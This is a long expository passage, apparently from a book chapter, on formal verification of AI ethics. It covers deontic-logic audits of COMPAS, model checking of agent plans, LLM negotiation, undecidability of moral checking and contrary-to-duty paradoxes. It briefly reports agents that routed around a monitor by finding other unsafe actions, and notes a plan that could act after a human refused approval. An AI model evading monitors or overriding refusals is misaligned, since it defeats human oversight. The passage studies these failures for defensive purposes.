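Almost every check described so far relied on rules that someone could read, such as the consequence engine's priority order or the aircraft's ranking of harms. A neural network has no such rules. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can identify which of them encode a priority such as putting people first.

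A language model has far too many possible inputs for a checker to ignore the numbers and try every input, as Dennis and colleagues did for the consequence engine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 100-word requests.

A program can sometimes check a whole range of inputs at once. The slides *Trustworthy AI New Properties for New Complex Systems* recommend such methods for learned systems. For a loan system, the program might take all incomes between €30,000 and €31,000 and calculate upper and lower bounds on the score. If both bounds fall on the same side of the approval threshold, everyone in that income range whose other inputs are the same gets the same decision. This suits a score with a few numerical inputs, but nobody can write down the set of all sentences that amount to manipulation.

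Drechsler and Plump consider it unrealistic to verify the internals of an arbitrary language model with current techniques. They suggest instead checking what surrounds the model, such as the tools it calls and the changes it makes to its memory.

### A reoffending score and a loan decision

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores a defendant's likelihood of reoffending from 1 to 10. In *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, Priya and Rao (2025) wrote five ethical properties for COMPAS and five for a loan-prediction system. Their logic combines the temporal operators G and F with O ("it is obligatory that") and P ("it is permitted that"), so ¬P means "it is forbidden that".

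Priya and Rao used automated theorem proving, not model checking. They gave the properties, along with recorded data about individuals, to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Z3 did not search through runs, and the check did not include the learned model itself. Each formula below applies to every person in the data, except loan property (c), which applies to every pair of people.

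| Property | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (a): may assess people with prior offences | G P(prior → assessed) | Held |
| COMPAS (b): must assess without sensitive attributes | O(¬sensitive → assessed) | Failed |
| COMPAS (c): must not label people reoffenders because of sensitive attributes | ¬P(sensitive → labelled) | Failed |
| COMPAS (d): must not label people without prior offences | ¬P(¬prior → labelled) | Failed |
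| COMPAS (e): people it labels can eventually appeal | G(labelled → F P appeal) | Held |
| Loan (a): must decide every application | G(applied → O(approved ∨ ¬approved)) | Held |
| Loan (b): must approve people with a good credit score or income | G((credit ∨ income) → approved) | Held |
| Loan (c): must treat similar people alike | O(similar → same decision) | Failed |
| Loan (d): must not decide by sensitive attributes | ¬P(sensitive → approved) | Failed |
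| Loan (e): people it refuses can eventually appeal | G(¬approved → F P appeal) | Held |

Priya and Rao conclude that neither system is ethical, because neither satisfies all five of its properties. But several of the formulas do not express the requirements next to them.

In loan property (d), "sensitive" is true of an applicant if she is a woman. The property forbids "if the applicant is a woman, the system approves the loan", which means it requires the negation, "the applicant is a woman and the system refuses the loan". Read literally, the property requires every applicant to be a woman whose loan the system refuses, so any dataset that includes a man violates it. By the same reasoning, COMPAS property (c) requires every defendant to be African-American and have a low score, and property (d) requires every defendant to have a low score and no prior offences.

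COMPAS property (b) fails for a different reason. Priya and Rao matched "assessed" to a data column that records whether the person went on to reoffend, so the formula requires every defendant who is not African-American to have reoffended. Some of them did not, so the failure does not show a fault in COMPAS.

The properties that held are not much more informative. Loan property (a) is true of any application, even one that nobody answers, because "approved or not approved" is always true. The data contained nothing about appeals, so for loan property (e) the algorithm counts everyone who was refused a loan as able to appeal.

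Loan property (c) is the most useful of the ten because it compares two people. If it fails, two applicants with similar credit scores and incomes got different decisions. Priya and Rao attribute the difference to gender, but gender isn't in the formula, and something else, such as the size of the loan, could explain it.

Another problem is that the printed algorithm introduces permission and obligation as symbols without any rules that connect them to the facts. Z3 could then make any one of the properties containing these symbols true by assigning them suitable values, so the reported failures must depend on something missing from the printed version.

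*Trustworthy AI New Properties for New Complex Systems* repeats the finding behind the best-known complaint about COMPAS: such scores are almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as white ones. Expressing this would require a formula that counts mistakes across whole groups, and none of the ten does.

Some of the framework's general axioms are also problematic. Under one axiom, any system with an added explanation tool is ethical, and under another, an ethical system is always fair. Together they imply that adding an explanation tool to COMPAS would make it fair forever.

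Better formulas could fix much of this, and checking recorded decisions is still useful. *Fair by design* (2024) notes that COMPAS is closed to the public, so its recorded decisions may be all that outsiders can check. Priya and Rao present their results as an illustration of the method and make no claim about deployed systems. Even with perfect formulas, the check would cover only the people in the data, so a system that discriminated against applicants over 80 would pass if the data included none.

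The formulas could also come from law. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) uses the same kind of logic for research that infers people's mental health from their financial data. It takes its obligations and prohibitions from an ethics review, the research literature and the EU AI Act. Someone still has to match each legal term to something in the data, the step where the COMPAS check went wrong.

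### Ethical properties during training

Checking recorded decisions reveals unfairness only after the system has acted. Drechsler and Plump want developers to consider ethical properties throughout development, an approach they call *formal raising*. It builds on "model raising", a recent proposal to teach a language model values from the start of its training instead of after it has acquired its abilities. Both ideas go back to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that engineers could build a child-like machine and educate it.

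In formal raising, the model proposes actions, and the ranking program described earlier compares them by the priority of the properties they violate. Developers could use the results in several ways:

- *As examples.* Suppose a model can either keep a secret or reveal it to prevent serious harm. Avoiding serious harm has priority 90 and privacy has priority 40, so revealing the secret becomes the preferred answer in the training data.
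- *As a penalty.* The training process could lower the model's score for each violation.
- *As a filter.* The program could remove bad actions before the model carries them out, and developers could train on the record of what it removed.
- *As a source of harder lessons.* If two actions tie, a human teacher could add a property or an example that separates them.

Only the ranking program exists so far. Drechsler and Plump demonstrated it on a few example actions, with the violations already labelled by hand, but did not train a model with it. The language for temporal properties is also a proposal. It would let developers require, for example, that a dangerous action never happens without authorisation, or that help arrives within two steps of a threat to someone's life.

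They suggest that a language model could draft such properties from policy documents, with human experts approving the result. The experts would have many errors to correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Stronger models may do better, but a wrong translation can look as precise as a correct one.

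Even if the whole process worked, the guarantee would not automatically apply to the trained model. Drechsler and Plump point out that training can strongly discourage a behaviour and still leave some chance of it. The guarantee would hold only where the model's proposed actions passed through the ranking program before being carried out, and only if the labels were correct. Formal raising might produce a model that proposes better actions, but developers would have to establish that by experiment.

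Another option is to check what the system has learned and then correct it. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas propose a deontic logic for agents that learn by trial and error. Designers can use it to find where an agent's policy conflicts with its obligations and how to change the policy to remove the conflict.

### Checking a plan before the agent acts

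A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, for example to send emails or transfer money. Some agents write their whole plan as a short program before they start. The network that wrote the program is unreadable, but the program is finite and has clear steps, so a model checker can search it.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses model checking on plans that agents write in a restricted form of Python. Its software turns each step of the plan into a state and each possible next step into a transition. It also records which tools the agent has already called and which data came from untrusted sources. A model checker then tests the plan against temporal rules before the agent calls any tool. If the plan breaks a rule, the software sends the language model a description of the counterexample and prompts it for a new plan.

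How often a loop in the plan will repeat is unknown, so the software allows any number of repetitions. This can cause false alarms, but it doesn't hide violations that depend on that number.

In one test, an agent handles a security alert about a computer that may have to come off the network. The rules include:

- ¬isolate U confirm: the agent does not isolate the computer until it has confirmed which one is affected (U means "until");
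- G(ticket opened → F(resolved ∨ escalated)): the agent eventually resolves or escalates every ticket it opens;
- G(isolate → approval requested): the agent isolates a computer only after requesting human approval.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe versions of it. The checker caught all seven, while a simplified version of an existing defence, which looks at one tool call at a time, caught one. The checker also caught the bad plan in each of four tests where a language model wrote the plans.

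The formula for the approval rule only checks that the agent has *requested* approval, although Nikolaou and colleagues describe the rule as human approval before strong action. In their safe plan, the agent requests approval and isolates the computer in the next step, without checking the answer. Unless the approval tool itself stops the plan, the agent could isolate the computer after a person had said no.

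The answer isn't available when the agent writes its plan, but the rule could require the plan to isolate the computer only on the branch where the answer is yes. Other facts can't be checked until the agent is running. The software could fully reproduce 22 of 28 security policies from the existing defence in advance. *MENTOR* (2026) describes rules about tool calls and their outcomes, but a program can check only some of these rules before the call.

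These rules concern security and procedure. Work that model-checks such plans against explicitly ethical or legal rules is hard to find, although some ethical rules have the same form, such as never sending a patient's records before the patient consents. But checking the plan can miss harm in what an email says, because the plan shows only that the agent will send it.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use a language model to read the text and use temporal logic to check the sequence of events. The language model labels each step with facts such as "invoice received" or "invoice paid". A separate program keeps track of what the rule still requires. If the rule is that the company must eventually pay every valid invoice, the program adds "eventually paid" to the requirements when an invoice arrives and removes it when the invoice is paid.

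This division of labour worked better than asking a language model to judge the whole record. Even small models used as labellers matched or beat the largest models tested as judges. In a separate experiment, smaller models made mistakes about a simple rule once about ten steps separated the two relevant events. The largest models handled that rule well but got worse on a more complicated one as the distance between events grew.

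Alamdari and colleagues prove that their program's verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect. They tested the program on package deliveries, cooking and school science, where the facts are fairly clear. Labelling whether a customer "consented" or a salesperson "misled" someone is much harder.

Blocking bad actions may also achieve less than expected. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, though, the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to continue. This is a single study, and better agents might look for a safe alternative.

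### Agents that negotiate

Language-model agents increasingly deal with one another, so the result of one agent's action can depend on how another responds. Rational verification can predict that response only if the other agent is rational. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) compares the behaviour of language-model agents with game-theoretic recommendations.

In their bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. A unit of A is worth 2 points to the first agent and 1 to the second, and the values are reversed for B. An even split gives each agent 150 points. If each takes all of the good it values more, both get 200, for a total of 400.

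The agents negotiated in free conversation, in a fixed message format, or in that format with a program checking each message. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials of each version with two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. The table shows the average total across trials that ended in a deal, as a percentage of the best possible total, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
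|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% (10.2) | 76.1% (9.3) |
| Fixed format | 75.8% (15.2) | 83.5% (6.6) |
| Fixed format with checks | 78.2% (8.3) | 82.8% (5.8) |

Splitting everything evenly would score 75%, so the agents did hardly better than that in free conversation. They always reached a deal with the fixed format. In free conversation they reached one in 90% of trials with Llama 3.1 and 93% with Llama 4 Scout, though the Llama 3.1 figure rises to about 97% after counting deals that the scoring program missed. The checks made the results more consistent but did not clearly improve the average.

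The other main task was an auction with three bidders, who valued the item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so no bidder can do better than to bid its true value. The bidder who valued the item at 90 won every time. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 did so in only one, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

Albayaydh and Zhao take this to mean that the auction's guarantee did not carry over to one of the models. But the inexact bids may still have been rational in the sense of a Nash equilibrium. If the others bid 40 and 65, the winner pays 65 and gains 25 whether it bids 75, 90 or 100. The inexact bids are risky only if a rival bids unexpectedly high. For example, a bid of 100 against a rival's 95 would win the item at a loss of 5.

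Similarly, an even split in the bargaining task can be a Nash equilibrium. If each agent accepts only an even split, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, although both would prefer the better deal. To test for equilibrium directly, researchers would have to keep one agent's strategy fixed and see whether the other could do better.

The results are still a problem for rational verification. The researchers wrote the agents' preferences, yet two models with the same preferences bid differently, so the preferences alone were not enough to predict the agents' behaviour. In one negotiation, an agent made a counter-offer and accepted it in the same message. A proof that considers only rational behaviour leaves out such runs. And if a company replaces the model behind its agent, the old proof may no longer describe how the agent behaves, even if the agent's instructions stay the same.

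Both models were well behind the best of 2026, and newer ones may come closer to the theory. The trials also paired each model only with itself, whereas real agents will often meet different models. In a third task, three agents had to divide up five jobs. They succeeded in only one of 24 attempts, which shows little except that the task was difficult.

The message-checking program works during the negotiation, like the software that enforces rules on a running robot. It returns a message to the sender if, for example, an offer skips a turn or changes the deadline. If an offer is valid but worse for the sender than its previous one, the program passes it on with a warning. In an auction, it also hides bids from the other bidders until the auction closes.

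This takes much less computation than model checking but, like other checks during operation, it covers only what actually happens. It also doesn't establish that an agent's strategy is rational. Albayaydh and Zhao add that it can't detect manipulation in ordinary language if the message follows the format. A seller's agent could falsely claim that another buyer is waiting, and the program would deliver the message as long as the turn number and the offer were valid.

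## Whether a general checker of moral behaviour can exist

A company that replaces the model behind its negotiating agent has to check the agent again, and the tools for this work only for particular kinds of system. A general checker would be more convenient. This program would take the code of any agent and a moral requirement φ, and determine whether the agent would always satisfy φ. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) compares this to the automatic tests that software companies run on each new version of a product. Developers would run the check before switching the agent on. This would matter most for an agent that can improve itself, because the agent would then at least be good when it started improving.

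No such program can exist, and the proof is short.

### From halting to harm

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose one could, and call it Halts. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which reads the code of any program and uses Halts to check whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. Contrary runs forever if Halts outputs yes, and stops if Halts outputs no. When Contrary is given its own code, it therefore runs forever if Halts outputs that it will stop, and stops if Halts outputs that it won't. Halts is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

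A general moral checker would do the job of Halts:

1. Take any program B and any input y for it.
2. Build a hospital robot that stands still in the corridor and simulates B on y, step by step.
3. If the simulation ever finishes, the robot knocks over the nearest patient.
4. Ask the checker whether this robot always satisfies G¬collision.

The robot is harmless exactly when B runs forever on y, so the checker's answer would determine whether B halts on y. No program can determine this for every B and y, so no program can be a general moral checker.

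A program can still do part of the task by simulating the robot, which will eventually reveal any harm the robot causes. But if there is none, the simulation never ends, so the program never confirms that the robot is harmless.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) uses a variant of the trolley problem to address the objection that no hospital would buy a robot that can spend forever on a calculation. An engineer suspected of sabotage has written the software for a railway switch and hands over the code. A robot guard must release her if the software can never send a train towards workers on a closed track, and must detain her if it can. One choice is right, the guard has all the information, and nothing depends on chance. The engineer also promises that the software always finishes quickly, in time proportional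 to the length of its input.

The promise doesn't help. The software could read an input of n signals, simulate only the first n steps of B, and misdirect the train if B stops within those steps. Every run is then short. If B stops after a million steps, inputs of fewer than a million signals are harmless and all others send the train at the workers. If B never stops, every input is harmless. The guard therefore still has to determine whether B halts.

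Englert and colleagues prove that no single robot can be right about every engineer. They describe the case as one in which a robot provably can't tell which choice is right, which is a little too strong. For any one engineer, either a robot that releases everybody or a robot that detains everybody makes the right choice, if only by luck. They make no claim about human guards, and they leave open how common the hard cases are.

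The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. This doesn't prevent a particular robot from behaving well, or a person from proving that it will. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a broader conclusion from the halting problem, that a machine can't determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search forever. Many machines can determine this, because their programs plainly stop.

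### Jilk's two kinds of claim

Jilk reaches the same result for agents that repeatedly act and then perceive what happens. A moral rule is a set of good histories, where a history is a sequence of actions and perceptions. An agent passes if it never turns a good history into a bad one. The proof uses Rice's theorem from 1953, which generalises Turing's result. By this theorem, if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that behaviour.

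Jilk's proof needs a small repair. It assumes that, for each thing the agent might perceive next, some action would keep the history good, but the agent has to act before it perceives. Suppose a robot has to move to the opposite side from a patient, who will step left or right a moment later. There is a right move for each case, so the assumption is met, but no single move is right for both. Every agent then fails, and a program that always answers "no" checks every agent correctly. The theorem holds if there is always an action that is good whatever the agent perceives next, and if some program can find that action.

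Jilk accepts that developers can prove things about a particular agent by hand, though they would have to repeat the proof after every change to its code. An option that takes less work is a "deontological governor", a separate program that lets an action through only if it obeys the rules, like the software that enforces rules on care robots. Developers could verify the governor once and leave it in place while the agent learns.

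The governor can apply only rules that a program can decide. It cannot apply the rule "Build only successors that will obey these rules", because that would need the general checker. It could instead require every successor to carry a copy of the same governor, but this would limit what successors can sense and do, and Jilk is not sure a program could always recognise a proper installation.

The rest of the paper makes a different kind of argument, about the physical world. People care about outcomes, and predicting outcomes requires a model of the world. Physical models are incomplete, small errors can grow quickly, and models of how people react are worse. A rule against killing can't list every method of killing, and a rule against causing death depends on how "cause" is defined, which was already a problem in the case of the man thrown from the overloaded boat.

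Jilk applies this to the belief-desire-intention agents of Fisher and colleagues. A robot could have a component with two possible outputs, "choose a good action" and "choose a bad action", that always produces the first. Proving that the component has good intentions would be easy but worthless, because the rest of the robot determines what happens. Fisher and colleagues' agents are much better than this component because their beliefs and goals affect what they do, but a proof about their intentions still leaves out the sensors and motors.

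| Jilk's claim | Depends on | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No program can verify every agent | Computability | Checking one agent, or one restricted kind |
| No program can decide which successors will obey the rules | Computability | Giving each successor the same governor |
| Nobody can guarantee good outcomes | Models of the world | Restricting the agent and its surroundings |
| Good intentions don't guarantee good actions | Models of the world | Evidence about sensors and motors |

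The computability claims would hold even in a simulated world whose laws the designers knew completely, and the claims about the world would hold even if a computer could solve the halting problem. Only the computability claims are theorems. How strongly the others apply depends on the setting, since a closed warehouse is far easier to model than a street. Jilk's conclusion that developers should stop speaking of certainty is therefore reasonable for a general-purpose agent in an open world, but it gives little reason to distrust a proof about a narrow machine when engineers can test the proof's assumptions.

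### What finite models cost

The impossibility proof rules out a checker that works for every program, including programs with unlimited memory or input. Model checkers avoid this problem by working on finite models. The backward search through the corridor had to end because it could add at most five states. Even halting is decidable for a program with fixed memory and no further input. If the program runs for more steps than it has possible states, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever.

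Designers can also write programs that a checker can handle. Englert and colleagues mention that a Pascal program without certain kinds of loop and jump always stops. Their railway switch example shows that this alone is not enough, and that designers must also limit the inputs. A hospital robot that works eight-hour shifts, with a fixed set of sensor readings each second, can receive only finitely many sequences of input in a shift.

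These restrictions have drawbacks. The proof for the eight-hour shift doesn't cover a robot that works a ninth hour without restarting. The robot may have to do without open-ended learning, which is often the reason for buying it. A checker that approves only programs in a suitable form will also reject some harmless ones. A robot guard that followed this policy would keep an honest engineer in custody if she had written her software in the wrong style.

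That seems acceptable if engineers know the policy beforehand. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar policy for autonomous machines, requiring the producer to supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof. The regulator then needs no general checker, because checking a finished proof line by line always ends. Software without a proof is not approved, even if it is harmless.

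### Time and memory

A finite search can still take far too long. Suppose a model of a hospital records only whether each of 30 patients is in bed. These 30 yes-or-no variables give 2³⁰ states, a little over a billion. The table assumes a checker that visits every state, at a billion states per second, and uses one bit of memory to mark each state visited.

| Variables | States | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
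| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 1 second | 134 megabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days | 141 terabytes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years | 144,000 terabytes |

A computer a thousand times faster could check a model with only about ten more variables in the same time. One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits, so a program that uses it freely can have about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. The symbolic methods mentioned earlier can help when the model has a regular structure.

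The moral theory affects the cost as well. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, begins with a consequentialist, for whom only outcomes matter. To isolate the cost of choosing, Stenseke supposes that an oracle instantly gives the moral value of any action or plan. The number of questions the agent has to ask depends on what it is choosing:

| Choice | Growth with n actions | 4 actions | 10 actions |
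|---|---|---|---|
| One action | n | 4 | 10 |
| One or two actions, in any order | n(n + 1)/2 | 10 | 55 |
| Any set of actions, in any order | 2ⁿ − 1 | 15 | 1,023 |
| Any set of actions, where order matters | roughly n! | 64 | 9,864,100 |

The agent can't simply add up the values of individual actions, because actions interact, as turning on the lights and evacuating people did in the burning house.

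Real agents have no oracle, so a consequentialist machine must also work out causes and probabilities in a changing world that it observes only in part. A machine that follows rules can sometimes avoid this, since checking "never enter without knocking" requires no forecast. But Stenseke finds other computational demands on rule-following machines, which come from very general rules, situations that depend on what others will do, and the logic and meaning of the rules. Virtue ethics, which Stenseke links to machines that learn good conduct from experience, adds the computation needed for learning.

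Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which follows if "perfect" means finding the exact best answer in every case. The earlier results on plans and equilibria also concern exact answers in the worst case. Small problems are still easy. Comparing the four sites in the emergency landing took almost no time.

Another possible reply is that morality requires only permissible actions, not the best ones. Stenseke answers that someone would then have to justify how far below the best an action may fall. That is true for a consequentialist who settles for "good enough", but some tests of permissibility, such as the deontological test for plans, don't depend on whether better alternatives exist.

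### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, requiring software to come with a proof would have kept most products off the market, because experts took years to write one. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code, which is the set of instructions the processor carries out. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

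The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it fails. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report, Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and then proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Claude also found faults that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. It is a real case like that of the railway switch, which fails only on very long inputs.

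None of this contradicts Turing's result, because Claude doesn't have to decide every case, and its failure to find a proof doesn't show whether the program is safe. Nobody has to trust Claude, either. *Prediction* (Kleppmann 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it and make the model try again. The arrangement that Englert and colleagues recommended in 2014 has become much more practical, at least for ordinary software.

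The guarantees cover only the properties, inputs and assumptions in each proof, and the programs ran on a single thread in a simulated Linux environment. More importantly for ethics, the researchers had a requirement to start from. Almost everyone agrees that an image decoder shouldn't crash, and the fuzz tests already expressed this in code, but nobody has a ready-made test for whether a care robot respects a patient. Writing for a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Metz likewise notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how an application should behave.

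A further experiment gives some idea of how much stating a requirement helps. In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), researchers looked for bugs that break a program's implicit rules without necessarily making it crash. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for 21 known bugs. By attempting informal correctness proofs, the model Claude Mythos 5 found eight of the bugs when it had to infer the broken rule from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule. Code review found 11 without the rule and 20 with it.

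Models are getting better at inferring such rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 when reviewing code without being told the rule, though newer models may have remembered some of the older bugs from training. A future model might also propose a plausible φ for the hospital corridor. But the researchers could check the models' answers on code because programmers had already fixed each bug, and the fixed version showed what the program should have done. If one model proposes that the robot may squeeze past a patient when the medicine is urgent and another proposes that it may not, there is no corrected version to check them against.

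## What a proof leaves undecided about right and wrong

People who disagree about whether a robot may squeeze past a patient can each write their own requirement φ. A model checker can work out what follows from each requirement, but it can't determine who is right. Even people who agree on what matters may not know the facts, or may find that a formula distorts what they mean. Some philosophers doubt that any set of rules could express what people mean.

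### Programs that disagree about a tram

Besides the lever and the bridge, philosophers often discuss killing one person and using the organs to save five. All three cases trade one life for five, but many people judge them differently. Dennis and Fisher point out that populations disagree about the correct answer to many such cases. A tester who doesn't know the correct output can't check whether a program produces it.

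They reply that engineers can still check whether the program follows its chosen theory, and whether it gives the right answer in scenarios where people agree, such as those with the aircraft and the smart home. Neither check requires settling the tram cases.

Testing programs against scenarios with agreed answers works, but it leaves a lot open. Suppose everyone agrees that the bystander must pull the lever if the side track is empty. This test rules out a program that only forbids doing harm, because that program would also permit standing by while five people die. A utilitarian program and a double-effect program both pass. Of the two tram cases, they differ only over pushing the man off the bridge, so the tests can't distinguish them without including that case, and people disagree about its answer. Each program could come with a valid proof that it follows its own theory.

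Some moral judgements are so obvious that people forget to write them down. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) mention an agent that doesn't know whether baking cakes or killing people is ethical. No moral philosopher would find this difficult, but a machine has no common sense unless someone supplies it. Charisi and colleagues suggest that ethicists work out the minimum set of judgements each kind of machine needs, instead of a general theory of right and wrong.

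Another response is to keep machines out of disputed cases. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (*Implementations in Machine Ethics*, 2020) object that deciding not to act is itself a moral decision. If a tram's controller hands control to a human one second before the junction, the five people die just as if it had chosen to do nothing.

Dennis and Fisher also consider machines that adapt to their users' values. If such a machine stored what it learned as explicit rules, it could recheck itself after each change and raise an alarm when a user's preferences conflicted with standard scenarios. This check would catch a user who taught a care robot to ignore falls, but not one who taught it a disputed view about the bridge.

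### Ten miners and two shafts

Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking one sends all the water into the other and kills anyone there. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the lowest miner drowns.

| Action | Survivors if miners are in A | Survivors if miners are in B | Expected survivors at even odds |
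|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Anyone who knew which shaft the miners were in would block it and save all ten. The rescuers therefore know that blocking neither shaft is not the best action given the facts. It is still the best action given their evidence, because they could save the tenth miner only by risking the lives of the other nine.

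For this gamble, a model checker's verdict depends on how many miners φ requires to survive. If φ requires at least nine, blocking neither shaft is the only adequate action, so it is necessary. If φ requires all ten, no action is adequate, and the rescuers have to choose the least bad one. Comparing worst runs favours blocking neither shaft, by nine survivors to none, but comparing best runs favours blocking one, by ten to nine.

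Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, presents a logic that uses the expected value instead. It derives the rescuers' obligation in four steps:

1. List the possible worlds. Each one records where the miners are and how many survive, and its value is the number of survivors.
2. For each action, keep only the worlds it could lead to. Blocking A leaves "in A, ten survive" and "in B, none survive".
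3. Average the values of the worlds that remain, treating them as equally likely. This gives 5, 5 and 9.
4. Compare the averages. The agent ought to perform an action, given a condition, if the condition holds afterwards and no alternative has a higher average.

The rescuers therefore ought to block neither shaft. This result follows from the definitions, but one of the printed axioms contradicts them. It makes "the agent ought to do this, given not-φ" equivalent to "this is possible, and it is not the case that the agent ought to do it, given φ". The rescuers have no obligation to block A under any condition, so wherever blocking A is possible, the axiom wrongly implies that they ought to block it. The axiom would be correct if its second half also required the action to have the highest average.

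Cignarale leaves unequal probabilities to future work, but they are easy to add by hand. If the miners are in A with probability p, blocking A saves 10p of them on average, which is more than the nine saved by blocking neither shaft only if p is above 0.9. Rescuers who are 80% sure the miners are in A should still block neither. If they are 99% sure, blocking A has the higher expected value, but blocking neither still has the better worst run. Cignarale describes expected value as only one possible attitude to such choices, and a designer who adopts it takes a moral position on risk.

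Acting well on poor evidence can still turn out badly. In Cignarale's second example, Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. The first drug almost always works, unless the patient has an allergy that makes it useless. The second works 40% of the time either way. Alice thinks the patient is as likely to have the allergy as not, so the first drug has an expected value of 50 and she ought to give it. But the patient is allergic, and Alice's colleague Bethany knows it. It follows in the logic that Bethany ought to tell Alice, because Alice would then choose the second drug.

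A proof about a machine can concern the facts or the machine's evidence about them. The proof about the aircraft concerned evidence, since it covered only what the aircraft believed about the landing sites. Alice's choice of the useless drug would pass a check of this kind. To protect the patient, φ must also require Bethany, or a machine in her position, to pass on what she knows.

### What to do after doing wrong

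The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle in 1963 about duties that arise when someone neglects another duty. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go.

These four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic adds an operator O, "it ought to be that", to ordinary logic, and one of its axioms is that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The second and third statements can each be translated in two ways:

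| Statement | First translation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Jones ought to go | O go | |
| If he goes, he ought to tell them | O(go → tell) | go → O tell |
| If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them | ¬go → O¬tell | O(¬go → ¬tell) |
| He doesn't go | ¬go | |

The first translation is inconsistent. The first two formulas imply O tell, and the last two imply O¬tell, so telling the neighbours is both obligatory and forbidden.

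Either alternative removes the contradiction but makes a statement redundant. The formula go → O tell follows from the fact that Jones doesn't go, because in this logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Similarly, O(¬go → ¬tell) follows from O go. By the same reasoning, O go implies that it ought to be that, if Jones doesn't go, he burns down his neighbours' house. These formulas can't express real duties, because they would follow whatever their second part was.

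Dropping the axiom against conflicting duties doesn't help either, because in the usual systems a single conflict would then make everything both obligatory and forbidden, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*. The first translation also leads to a problem known as the pragmatic oddity. Suppose you ought to keep a promise to help a friend on Friday, and if you don't, you ought to apologise on Saturday. Once you break the promise, the logic implies that you ought to keep it and also apologise for not keeping it.

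In a later logic, José Carmo and Andrew Jones use a conditional operator, O(B/A), which roughly means that B is obligatory in any situation where A can no longer be changed. They use it to derive two kinds of duty, ideal and actual. If you have decided to break a promise, your ideal duty is to keep it and not apologise, but your actual duty is to apologise. The two duties no longer contradict each other. According to the encyclopedia entry, however, "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and it is unclear which kind of duty should guide action.

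*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) treats a duty as a constraint that the program drops once someone has violated it. If Jones doesn't go, the program stops requiring him to go and accepts only the outcome in which he doesn't tell his neighbours. This is simpler, and it suits a machine that has to decide what to do next. But if the input doesn't specify whether Jones goes, the program accepts two outcomes, one in which he goes and tells them and one in which he does neither. A robot choosing between them would have no reason to go, although going was the original duty.

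Some logicians separate the duties by time, since Jones's duty to go ends when it is too late to go. For example, *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) lets actions create duties that last until something ends them, so an agent that unlocks a door has to get it locked again. Time doesn't solve every version of the puzzle. Gupta and colleagues mention three rules that apply at the same moment: there ought to be no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs if there are no dogs, and there ought to be warning signs if there are dogs.

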